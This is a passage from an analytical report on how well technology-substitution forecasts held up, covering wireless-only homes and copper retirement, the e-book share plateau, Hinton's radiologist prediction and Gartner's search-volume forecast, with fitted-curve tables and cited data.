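Someone refitting the curve in 2013 would have had ten years of data. Telecompetitor's *CDC* reported that 39.4% of homes were wireless-only in the first half of that year and that growth had slowed to a six-year low. The refitted forecast depends on the assumed ceiling. The table shows the original curve and two possible revisions. One keeps the 100% ceiling and passes through the 2006 and 2013 figures. The other estimates the ceiling from the 2003 and 2013 figures and the 17.5% that the survey found in early 2008.

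| Period | Actual | Fitted to 2003–06 | Fitted to 2006–13, ceiling 100% | Fitted to 2003–13, ceiling estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2013 | 39% | 69% | 39% | 39% |
| Second half of 2016 | 51% | 91% | 60% | 46% |
| Second half of 2024 | 79% | Over 99% | 92% | 48% |

The 2024 figure counts adults rather than homes, but the two measures were only about a point apart in 2013. The estimated ceiling of 48% was too low, and the actual share passed it within three years. Wagenvoort's simulations erred in the same direction. The revision that kept the 100% ceiling was more accurate, but it was still 13 points too high by 2024.

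The substitution rate, k, fell from 0.42 before 2006 to 0.24 between 2006 and 2013 and about 0.16 since 2016, so no single value describes the whole substitution. At the latest rate, 90% of adults would live in wireless-only homes around 2030, and the takeover would last about 24 years instead of ten.

The logistic curve assumes that all remaining users are equally likely to switch, but landline users were not. In late 2016, more than 70% of adults aged 25 to 34 lived in wireless-only households, as did more than 70% of adults who rented their homes. Many young people never ordered a landline when they set up a home. Older couples who had used the same number for thirty years had to cancel an existing landline, and cable companies often included one in the price of broadband. The early data came mainly from people who found it easiest to do without a landline.

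The curve from 2003–06 gives 44% of homes wireless-only in late 2010, but the survey found about 30%. This slower pace is also consistent with the error in Technology Futures' forecast, since the firm's model would have overestimated the loss of lines if it had assumed a speed similar to the curve's.

Mobile phones became common long before most homes gave up their landlines. In June 2006 Americans had 217 million mobile subscriptions and 172 million switched landlines, according to the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition*, yet only a tenth of homes had given up the landline. In early 2013, 39.4% of homes had no landline, and another 15.7% had one but took all or nearly all their calls on mobile phones. Most homes therefore relied on mobile phones about three years before the wireless-only share passed 50%. To predict when telephone companies could remove their copper lines, a forecaster would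 have needed the wireless-only share, which was the slowest of these measures to rise.

### Switching off the copper

A telephone company has to maintain its cables and exchanges even when most customers have left. The number of copper customers fell by 81% between 2014 and 2024, so if the cost of the network had stayed the same, the cost per remaining customer would have risen more than fivefold. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) mentions one provider that spends about $6 billion a year on copper lines. Thieves also steal the cable for its metal.

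American law does not let a carrier end a telephone service without the FCC's permission. The FCC (2025) took the first steps to speed up the process in March of that year, while requiring that customers who moved to new networks could get services at similar or lower prices. A year later it unanimously adopted broader changes, in FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026):

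- **New customers.** Companies may stop selling old copper voice and slow data services to new customers without applying first.
- **Existing customers.** A company that wants to end a service altogether must still apply, but a 31-day automatic approval period now covers every application.
- **Notice.** Companies no longer file notices of copper retirements with the FCC. They must still publish their plans and tell the carriers that connect to their networks, as TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026) explains.
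- **State rules.** The order overrides state and local requirements that would prevent a company from ending old services or retiring old networks with federal approval.
- **Emergency calls.** Companies that end services linking one network to another must keep emergency calls to 911 working.

The rules for retiring copper became easier in 2026, though companies had already retired some before then. The change came about ten years after half of American homes had become wireless-only and at least twenty years after mobile subscriptions overtook landlines. AT&T plans to retire most of its copper network by the end of 2029, whereas GTE's Florida managers had expected to retire most of theirs by the late 1990s.

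Once a company closes its copper service to new customers, households that gave up their copper landline cannot get it back, even while the network still serves their neighbours. Old copper telephones drew power from the exchange, so they worked in a power cut, whereas fibre equipment and mobile masts need electricity or batteries on site. The FCC argues that the newer networks are more reliable overall because copper corrodes, is damaged by floods and takes longer to repair.

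Britain found out late how many people still relied on its traditional telephone network. BT, the former state monopoly, planned to switch the network off in December 2025, and its network company, Openreach, stopped selling new lines on it in September 2023. But many elderly and disabled people wear alarms that call for help over the landline, and some of these failed after their owners moved to internet-based calls. In 2024 BT postponed the switch-off to January 2027. Much of the copper will stay in use for broadband after that. Alarms were among the hardest uses to replace, and such uses make a technology difficult to withdraw, but a forecast based on how many people make calls from landlines would not have counted the alarms.

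## E-books and printed books

Landlines outlasted most forecasts but kept losing households. E-books caught on much faster, but then their share of sales stopped growing. Amazon released its Kindle e-reader in November 2007, and by 2012 e-books had gone from under 1% to about 20% of American sales of trade books, meaning books for general readers rather than students or professionals. Their share has never been much higher than that.

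### Forecasts that e-books would overtake print

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a conference in August 2010 that printed books would be "dead" within five years. According to Stabroek News' *The evolution of books* (2010), he pointed to Amazon's announcement that it was selling more e-books than hardcovers. That was weak evidence, since it left out paperbacks and came from one shop, which also sold the reading device. E-books had about 6% of American trade sales that year. He repeated the forecast on CNN in October, as Combs (2010) reported in *Will physical books be gone in five years?*

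Negroponte had made a similar prediction before. A 1995 magazine column in Elon University's database of predictions reported that he expected digital information to replace printed material by 2000. The columnist joked that in 2000 Negroponte would again be predicting that print had five years left.

The consulting firm PwC forecast e-book sales in its yearly media outlook. In 2012 it expected e-books to take half of American spending on consumer books by 2016, according to paidContent's *What will the global e-book market look like by 2016?*. A year later it forecast that e-book sales would reach $8.2 billion in 2017 and exceed print sales, according to paidContent's *PwC* (2013). Publishers Weekly's *PwC Predicts Slow Growth* reports that in 2014 a PwC partner said consumer books would reach a "tipping point" in 2018. Each new edition put the date a year later. For Britain, The Independent's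 *E-books to overtake printed books by 2018, report says* covers PwC's 2014 forecast.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negroponte: printed books dead within five years | 2010 | E-books had 18% of US trade sales in 2015 |
| PwC: e-books half of US consumer book spending in 2016 | 2012 | 14% |
| PwC: US e-book sales of $8.2 billion in 2017, above print | 2013 | About $2.0 billion, 13% |
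| PwC: US tipping point in 2018 | 2014 | About 12% |
| PwC: UK e-books £1 billion and print £912 million in 2018 | 2014 | About £300 million and £2.1 billion in 2025 |

PwC's 2013 forecast put the American consumer book market at $16.1 billion in 2017. The actual figure was $15.95 billion, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trade Remained Publishing's Brightest Spot in 2017* (2018). However, PwC's forecast for the e-book part of that market was four times too large.

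Tim Waterstone, who founded Britain's largest bookshop chain, disagreed with PwC in 2014. He said that the e-book share was already falling in America and that Britain would follow. He had an obvious interest in print, but he was right about both countries.

### Fitting the early years

The table below compares e-books' share of American trade sales, measured by publishers' revenue, with two Fisher–Pry curves that have a ceiling of 100%. The first is the best fit to the data for 2008–2012. The second passes through only the data for 2011 and 2012, when growth had already slowed.

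The shares come from estimates by the Association of American Publishers, the industry's trade body. The main reports are Publishers Weekly's *Tracking the Transition* (2011) for the first three years, *Trade Books a Winner in 2012* (2013), *Book Sales Down Slightly in 2015* (2016) and *Publishing Sales Finished 2.6% Below 2021 Last Year* (2023), and, for 2025, the association's *AAP StatShot Annual Report*. Some shares are calculated from sales totals. The association has revised its totals several times, so a one-point difference between years means little.

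| Year | E-books' share | Curve fitted to 2008–12 | Curve through 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.5% | 0.7% | – |
| 2009 | 2.1% | 1.8% | – |
| 2010 | 6.2% | 4.7% | – |
| 2011 | 15.0% | 12% | 15% |
| 2012 | 20.2% | 27% | 20% |
| 2013 | 20.7% | 50% | 27% |
| 2014 | 20.8% | 74% | 34% |
| 2015 | 17.9% | 88% | 43% |
| 2016 | 14.0% | 95% | 52% |
| 2017 | 12.8% | 98% | 61% |
| 2018–20 | About 12% | Over 99% | 69–82% |
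| 2021–23 | About 11% | Over 99% | 87–93% |
| 2024–25 | 10% | Over 99% | 95–97% |

The first curve has k = 1.01 a year and a takeover time of 4.4 years, far shorter than those of margarine or synthetic fibres. It was 30 percentage points too high after one year and 85 too high after five. The second curve is much slower and passes half in 2016, the year PwC forecast in 2012. PwC's mistake was to assume that growth would continue well beyond a fifth of the market, though the speed it assumed was not especially reckless.

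By May 2013, a few weeks before PwC repeated its forecast, there was a sign that e-book growth was slowing. *Trade Books a Winner in 2012* noted that e-book sales had risen by $933 million in 2012, compared with $1.24 billion in 2011. The e-book share had gained about 9 points between 2010 and 2011, when it averaged between 10% and 11%, but only about 5 points the following year. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so if the growth was logistic, the ceiling was about 21%.

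But a forecaster could not have relied on that calculation. Fitting a curve to the latest three shares each year, and letting the data set the ceiling, gives a ceiling of 12% with data up to 2010, 36% with data up to 2011, and 22% with data up to 2012. The last estimate proved very accurate, but the similar fit to American homes without landlines gave a ceiling that was far too low. The 2012 sales figures did not show whether the e-book ceiling would also be too low.

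Britain has a less complete record, but its e-book share also stayed low. TeleRead reports that in a large survey of British book buyers by Nielsen, a market research company, e-books rose from 20% of purchases in 2012 to 25% in 2013. British publishers' digital sales fell for the first time in 2015, from £563 million to £554 million, according to Fortune (2016). In 2025 e-books brought in about £300 million, or 12%, of consumer publishers' £2.6 billion revenue, including exports. The e-book figure is the digital total in Print Business' *Publishing figures prove books retain their appeal* minus audiobooks.

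### One market, several ceilings

The overall share averages very different markets. The next table breaks down American sales in 2013, using Publishers Weekly's *Book Sales Dipped in 2013* (2014).

| Category | Part of trade sales | E-books' share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Adult fiction | 34% | 38% |
| Adult nonfiction | 32% | 13% |
| Children's and young adult fiction | 20% | 12% |
| Religion | 9% | 11% |
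| Children's and young adult nonfiction | 4% | About 4% |

If every adult novel had been sold as an e-book that year and nothing else had changed, e-books would have had 42% of the market. PwC's forecast of half the market therefore required large e-book gains in nonfiction or children's books. A PwC partner expected nonfiction, children's books and books with colour photographs to start catching up with romance and science fiction. But e-books' share of the children's and young adult market fell from 8.6% in 2012 to 3.3% in 2016, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Book Publishing Annual StatShot Survey Reveals Religious Crossover and Inspirational Books* (2017).

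The share of e-books varies even more among narrower genres. In 2015 e-books made up 60% of the romances sold, 51% of mysteries and thrillers, and 2% of children's nonfiction, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print Books, E-tailers Gained in Popularity in 2015* (2016). John Thompson, a sociologist at the University of Cambridge, found that e-books' share levelled off at around 60% in romance and at 15 to 25% in many kinds of nonfiction.

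How far e-books replaced print in romance depends on the measure. The 2015 figures come from sales data. In a Nielsen survey of buyers, described in Publishers Weekly's *Another E-book Dip* (2014), e-books made up only 36% of romances and 32% of mysteries, and paperbacks had a larger share of both. In both sources, the e-book share was much higher in these genres than in the rest.

E-books also seem to have helped displace mass-market paperbacks, the small, cheap format in which many romances and thrillers used to appear. The format's share of American trade sales fell from 11% in 2008 to about 1% in 2024, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishing Industry Sales Saw Modest Gains in 2024*. A forecast that e-books would replace this format would have been nearly right.

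### Explanations for the plateau

The most debated explanation in publishing is price. Until 2010 Amazon set its own e-book prices, typically about $10 for a bestseller. That year most of the largest publishers switched to agency pricing, under which the publisher sets the retail price and the shop takes a commission. *Gutenberg's Revenge* (2018), in PwC's magazine strategy+business, puts Apple's prices at $13 to $15. The US Justice Department sued Apple and five publishers in 2012 for conspiring to raise prices, and the settlements allowed retailers to discount again for about two years. Agency pricing returned in 2014, and Printing Impressions' *2015 U.S. Book Publishing Revenue Flat* reports that some in the industry blamed the higher prices for the fall in e-book sales. By 2018 a bestselling novel cost $14.99 as an e-book and $12.38 as a paperback.

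Higher prices could explain the drop after 2014, but they don't explain well why growth stopped. E-books' share more than tripled between 2010 and 2012, mostly under agency pricing, and stopped growing while discounts were allowed. In 2013 publishers sold 10% more e-books but earned slightly less from them, so lower prices explain some of that year's standstill in revenue.

Price also explains little of the difference between genres, because the same companies published thrillers, histories and picture books and used the same pricing system for all three. Screen fatigue among office workers, another common explanation, doesn't account for much of the difference either, because thriller readers work in offices too.

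The physical qualities of paper are a better explanation by this test. People read a romance or a thriller once, from beginning to end, and keen readers get through many of them, so instant delivery and easy storage matter more than a handsome object. Picture books need large colour pages, and buyers often give them as presents or keep them on display. NielsenIQ's *One in a million* reports that in Britain print accounts for 98% of purchases of books by Julia Donaldson, who writes picture books, and 53% of purchases of books by the thriller writer Lee Child. Some of the evidence for this explanation was available early, although such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. In 2010 e-books already had 13.6% of adult fiction sales, compared with 6.4% of the whole trade market, according to beSpacific's *BookStats Publishing Formats Highlights*.

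E-books also did not keep getting cheaper the way solar panels and batteries did. Removing the cost of printing and shipping was a one-time saving, and the author, editor and retailer still have to be paid. Music prices fell much further, from 99 cents a song to about $10 a month for almost all music. Amazon offered a similar subscription for books, Kindle Unlimited, but the five largest publishers kept their titles out of it.

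Romance may have gone digital because its e-books were cheap or because the genre suits a screen. Self-published authors sell many cheap romances. In Britain, TeleRead reports, self-published titles made up one in five e-books bought in 2013 but only 12% of e-book spending, so they cost a little over half as much as other e-books. Figures from Penguin Random House, the largest trade publisher, help separate the two explanations because they cover only its own books. The company told its authors that e-books brought in 40 to 50% of revenue in genres such as romance and thrillers, and 25 to 30% for literary novels. Fiction that suits the format thus earned close to half its revenue from e-books without self-published bargains, and cheap titles probably account for some of the rest of the shift to e-books.

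### Cheap titles that the statistics miss

The association's figures leave out titles without an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a commercially published book. Most of these are self-published e-books sold only through Amazon. The figures also leave out what Kindle Unlimited pays their authors, and they count audiobooks separately. Some writers on publishing therefore argue that print only appears to have survived, and that readers moved to digital books that nobody counts.

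The missing e-book sales are large, but far too small to bring e-books level with print. American trade publishers earned about $16.6 billion from print and about $2.2 billion from e-books in 2025. Kindle Unlimited paid out almost $700 million that year, according to The New Publishing Standard. Adding all of it to recorded American e-book sales, although some went to authors outside the United States, would raise the e-book share from 10% to about 13%. E-books would need about $14.4 billion in uncounted revenue to match print, some twenty times the Kindle Unlimited payments.

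Revenue understates sales of cheap books, so the number of copies sold is a fairer measure. In 2016 American publishers sold about 1.9 billion printed trade books and 348 million e-books. The e-book figure leaves out self-published titles, but readers would have had to buy more than four uncounted e-books for every counted one to match print. In Britain, where the Nielsen survey does include self-published titles, they made up one in five e-books.

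E-books and audiobooks together made up about a third of British book purchases in 2025, according to NielsenIQ's *The UK Book Consumer 2025*, so print still had about two-thirds. The survey counts purchases, and someone who reads twenty novels a month through an e-book subscription may buy none. Heavy readers of romance and crime probably read more digitally than sales figures show.

The objection applies more strongly to the fall in e-books' share since 2014. Amazon told Publishers Weekly in 2018 that its Kindle book sales grew in 2017, when the association recorded a decline, and that subscriptions and independent authors did especially well. Some of the apparent return to print may therefore be a move from counted e-books to uncounted ones. Some readers also moved to audio, which overtook e-books in 2024. E-books and digital audiobooks together had 21.5% of American trade sales in 2025,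 about one percentage point less than in 2013.

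## AI in place of radiologists and search engines

Forecasts about AI are often about a job or a product when the evidence behind them concerns a task. Reading X-rays is one of many tasks in a radiologist's job, and looking things up is a task people do with a search engine. AI can take over a task while the job survives, either because the job includes other work or because the amount of work grows. It can also take over a task within an existing product, which keeps its name and customers. Two well-known forecasts, one about radiologists and one about search engines, have now reached their target dates, and how accurate they were depends on whether the forecaster meant the task, the job or the product.

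### "Stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Hinton allowed for some delay: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

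The economist Joshua Gans was there, and recalls that two other leading AI researchers on the stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, raised no objection. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from Hinton's recommendation that hospitals should stop training people for the job. Hinton was an expert on what AI could do, but the recommendation also depended on medical law, insurance and the demand for scans.

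Hinton's deadlines were therefore 2021 and, at the latest, autumn 2026. He didn't say which scans he meant or how to measure "better". Before the second deadline, a commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed testing the prediction by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained physician. This test is stricter than Hinton's wording, because a system could read scans better than radiologists and still be unable to do the rest of their work.

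### Reading scans better

The best evidence on accuracy comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) collects the results.

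| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The difference in cancers found between screenings could easily be chance, but the trial only needed to show that AI support was no worse. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is less concerned about harmless cancers because most of the extra ones were small but invasive. The panel also cites non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17 to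 18%.

This trial does not quite test Hinton's claim, because it compared one radiologist using AI against two radiologists. The AI system replaced most of the second readings, cutting the total by 44%, from 200 for every 100 women to about 112. Every woman still had at least one reader, and roughly one in eight had two.

Studies of AI working alone give a more mixed picture. In data from Norway's screening programme, four systems had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93. The AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without. The Norwegian researchers suspect that such systems may be reaching a plateau. They compared two versions of one system and found that the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For cancers that surfaced between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%. The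 upgrade brought the system closer to the radiologists' findings but didn't help it find more of the cancers they had missed. Still, a top score for nearly half of the missed cancers suggests that the system could already detect some that radiologists did not, although it also gives that score to many healthy women.

Most radiology products answer one narrow question about one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. General-purpose AI models can be given any scan. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), researchers at Ashoka University in India tested them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45% and the best AI model 30%. Two months later, the team's update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported a score of up to 57% for a new Google model.

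A second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, also asked for a confidence rating. It deducted points for confident wrong answers but not for "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists, and the gap in scores came largely from models guessing when they should have passed the case on. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

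By the scoring rule, the accuracy claim was wrong at the five-year limit and is partly right at the ten-year limit. Breast screening with AI support does better than screening by two radiologists, and the best general models are close to radiologists on hard cases if overconfidence is not penalized. This is much closer to Hinton's forecast than most accounts suggest, though "completely obvious" was a poor description of something that took about ten years and is still not quite settled.

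The number of approved products is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of March 2026, including 1,164 for radiology, according to RT Medical. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,600 by September. Most came through a streamlined route for devices similar to ones already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Authorisation allows companies to sell the devices, so the totals don't measure how often hospitals use them.

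### More radiologists, better paid

On jobs, Hinton's prescription turned out badly. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. That was slightly faster than population growth. Some large hospitals added radiologists much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, but the clinic is not typical because it is famous and attracts patients from far away.

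Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, Gans notes. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 that year, up 9% from a year earlier. A slightly earlier figure, $520,000, was 48% above the 2015 level, while consumer prices had risen by about a third. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open job advertisements for radiologists, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old. Recruiters have an interest in shortages and may count one vacancy twice, but the pay and training figures also suggest a shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that Britain has 32% fewer consultants than it needs, according to the AI company Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

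Radiology training in the United States takes four years after a general first year. If programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting doctors in 2017, no new radiologists would have finished training from 2021 to 2026. By a rough calculation, at about 1,100 places a year, the country would now have more than 6,000 fewer radiologists, a loss of around 15% from a workforce already too small to fill its vacancies. If Hinton had been right and programmes had kept training radiologists, several thousand doctors would have had to retrain for other specialties. Retraining them would have been expensive, but hospitals could have cut admissions once they saw the systems working.

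### Why the job outlasted the forecast

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans, according to Deena Mousa's analysis, as summarised by Gans. They spend the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and deciding how to scan. Some also carry out image-guided procedures.

If AI support cuts reading time by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, total work per scan falls by about 15%, and a 17% rise in scans would cancel the saving. If AI did all the reading, work per scan would fall by a third, and hospitals would need 50% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. These figures assume that other work grows in line with scans. They also somewhat overstate AI's savings in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove.

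Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each finding is true or false.

The number of scans has been rising because the population is ageing and more people have health insurance, and cheaper reading could raise it further. But hospitals also need technologists to run the scanners, and they are scarce. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, some 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, so a shortage of technologists is weak evidence against it, but the shortage limits how much the number of scans can grow.

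Payment rules and liability would have protected radiologists' jobs even if AI had been ready sooner. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Private insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty system could harm many patients before anyone noticed. A company that retrains its model may need fresh approval from the FDA, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a market report by the data firm MedScout, which concludes that payment determines which imaging tools spread and that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more work with the staff they have.

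AI can sometimes overcome these obstacles. In a trial of 900 people, an AI system for diabetic eye disease met the FDA's targets, with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and no specialist checked its readings. AI can do this one task without a human reader, though ophthalmologists still have plenty of work.

### Early or wrong

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about timing but not direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Stellar Moments reports that he told the BBC his timing was off by a factor of two, or perhaps three.

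He explained further in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper readings lead to more scans. He had also misjudged the job because he was picturing a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. He now calls the forecast "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. He said about a hundred systems had been approved, but the FDA's radiology list has more than ten times that many.

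The defence that the forecast was right but too early works well for the task of reading scans. If the five-year timeline was off by a factor of two, the date moves to 2026, which test results make look reasonable for some kinds of scan. A factor of three moves it to 2031, which people can also check. Nobody can score the claim that AI will read nearly all scans "in the end", because it has no date.

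Hinton's prediction is much harder to defend as a claim about radiologists' jobs. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on the date, since a hospital that needs them in 2026 isn't helped by the possibility that it won't in 2040. It also assumed that a radiologist's job consists of reading scans, an assumption he has since withdrawn. Gans and his co-authors had already questioned it in their book *Prediction Machines*, published two years after the speech. They listed five roles that would remain for humans in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overriding it. They gave no numbers, so their forecast can be judged only on its direction, which was right.

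The job forecast could still come true. American demand for imaging is projected to grow by up to 25% over the coming decades. If AI took over all reading and scans rose by only that much, hospitals would need about 17% fewer radiologists. Whether that happens depends on how much cheaper readings raise demand, and on whether the law continues to require a physician's final reading. That requirement may become harder to justify. In a trial of written cases that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If results for scans come to resemble those, requiring a human reader could reduce accuracy. But Sánchez also found experiments in which wrong AI advice badly misled readers, and nobody would catch such errors if the system worked alone.

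Gans thinks that because radiologists' jobs were clearly at risk and have survived, people can be more confident that AI won't displace other workers. That would have been a poor inference for most of the past ten years, because AI could not yet do the whole task. Hinton expects a different outcome in call centres, because customers would not complain much more if answers were cheaper.

### A 25% fall in search

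Gartner, a research and consulting firm, made the best-known forecast about search engines. In February 2024 it predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026, as Search Engine Land reported, and that search marketing would lose market share to chatbots and other virtual agents. Gartner reasoned that people would ask assistants such as ChatGPT questions they had previously typed into Google.

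Some observers doubted Gartner's prediction at the time. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* pointed out that Microsoft's Bing had added a chatbot in 2023 and gained almost no market share. But in Search Engine Roundtable's poll, *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024), most search specialists expected search volume to change.

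The forecast specifies an amount and a date, so it is easier to check than Hinton's forecast about jobs. However, the public version left out the starting year, and "by 2026" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. The forecast was also about search volume, not market share. If people ask 50% more questions in total and chatbots answer a quarter of them, search engines lose 25% of the market but their volume grows by 12.5%.

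Google's own statements are the most direct evidence of search volume. In March 2025 Google said it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, about 14 billion a day. It gave no comparable figure for 2023 or 2024, so this number alone can't show whether searches rose or fell. Its executives have repeatedly told investors that the number of queries is growing, and its parent company, Alphabet, reported record use of search at the end of 2025. Google has an incentive to present search as healthy, but misleading investors about a 25% fall would be a serious legal risk. These statements are therefore good evidence that no such fall had taken place worldwide, but much weaker evidence of the size of any growth.

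Alphabet's search revenue rose 17% in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue depends on the number and price of advertisements as well as on searches, so it could rise while search volume fell. The increase does count against Gartner's claim about marketing. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT only in early 2026, so advertisers could not have moved spending there from Google before then.

In May 2025, Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's web browser had fallen the previous month for the first time, a possible sign that AI was replacing search engines. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true if people had moved from the browser to Google's own app. Cue was testifying in a case that threatened the roughly $20 billion a year that Google paid Apple, and evidence of new competition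 helped to defend those payments.

Datos, which runs an independent panel recording what a sample of people do in their browsers, found with the marketing researcher Rand Fishkin that American searches on Google rose by more than 20% between 2023 and 2024. Datos then reported that the average American user made nearly 20% fewer Google searches in late 2025 than a year before, while the fall in Europe was only 2 or 3%. If the two American figures are comparable, use per person was back to roughly its 2023 level. A forecaster who predicted a steep fall could therefore claim to have been nearly right about the United States only by measuring from 2024. Panels of this kind track desktop browsers better than phone apps, and counts of searches per user miss any growth in the number of users.

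Counts of chatbot messages can be used to check whether chatbot use was large enough to cut Google searches by 25%. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, and its researchers classed about a quarter of conversations as seeking information. That suggests some 600 million search-like messages a day, or about 4% of Google's volume. A 25% fall would have meant 3.5 billion fewer Google searches a day, so each of these messages would have had to replace about six searches. That seems too many, although one long answer can save two or three. The calculation covers only ChatGPT in mid-2025, and use of AI assistants has grown since.

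In a Gartner survey of 377 Americans, only about a third said that chatbots were as good as search engines for learning new information, and Gartner (2026) concluded that the new tools were "far from replacing traditional channels". The margin of error is about five points, and the survey asked about usefulness rather than how often people search. Still, this conclusion is very different from Gartner's 2024 forecast.

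Google says it received more queries at the end of 2025 than two years earlier, so the forecast was wrong about the direction of total search volume, and the 25% fall counts as "not reached". Desktop searches per American did fall, but late and from a higher starting point.

### When the search engine supplies the AI answer

The verdict on Gartner's forecast depends on counting every Google query as a traditional search, even when the user reads an AI-written answer. In May 2024, three months after the forecast, Google began placing AI-written summaries above its links for American users. By mid-2025 more than 2 billion people a month saw them, and Google had added an "AI Mode" that answers in conversation. In late 2024, OpenAI had also given ChatGPT the ability to search the web and link to pages.

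The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. If total searches had risen by 10% since Gartner's forecast, searches that returned only links would have fallen to 0.82 × 1.10, or about 90% of their earlier number. If summaries had appeared on 32% of searches, the fall would have been about 25%, as Gartner predicted, even though total searches had grown. Whether the forecast was right would then depend on whether searches with AI summaries count as traditional search.

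Plug-in hybrids cause a milder version of this problem in counts of electric cars, because a forecaster can decide in advance whether to include them. Google's AI summaries are harder to classify, because the company decides search by search whether to show one and often changes its rules. The Fisher–Pry model needs two technologies whose shares add up to 100%, but a query that shows a summary can belong to both. Many users also don't see the mixture as a clear improvement. In Gartner (2025), 41% of consumers said AI summaries made searching more frustrating than the traditional method.

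Publishers and shops care less about which product supplied an answer than about whether the reader visited their pages. In Pew's data, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because summaries appear more often for questions with short answers, where people would click less anyway. A forecast of a 25% fall in visits from search engines to other websites would at least have been unambiguous, and a newspaper could have checked it against its own records.

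## How forecasts and growth curves score across many technologies

The cases described so far may make forecasters look worse than they are, because people retell forecasts that went badly wrong, like the one of 900,000 mobile phones, far more often than ordinary ones. Several researchers have instead graded whole books or databases of forecasts. Most of those forecasts are about whether and when something would happen, and few give a share. The best evidence on shares and ceilings comes from fitting growth curves to data from the early years of many technologies.

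### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

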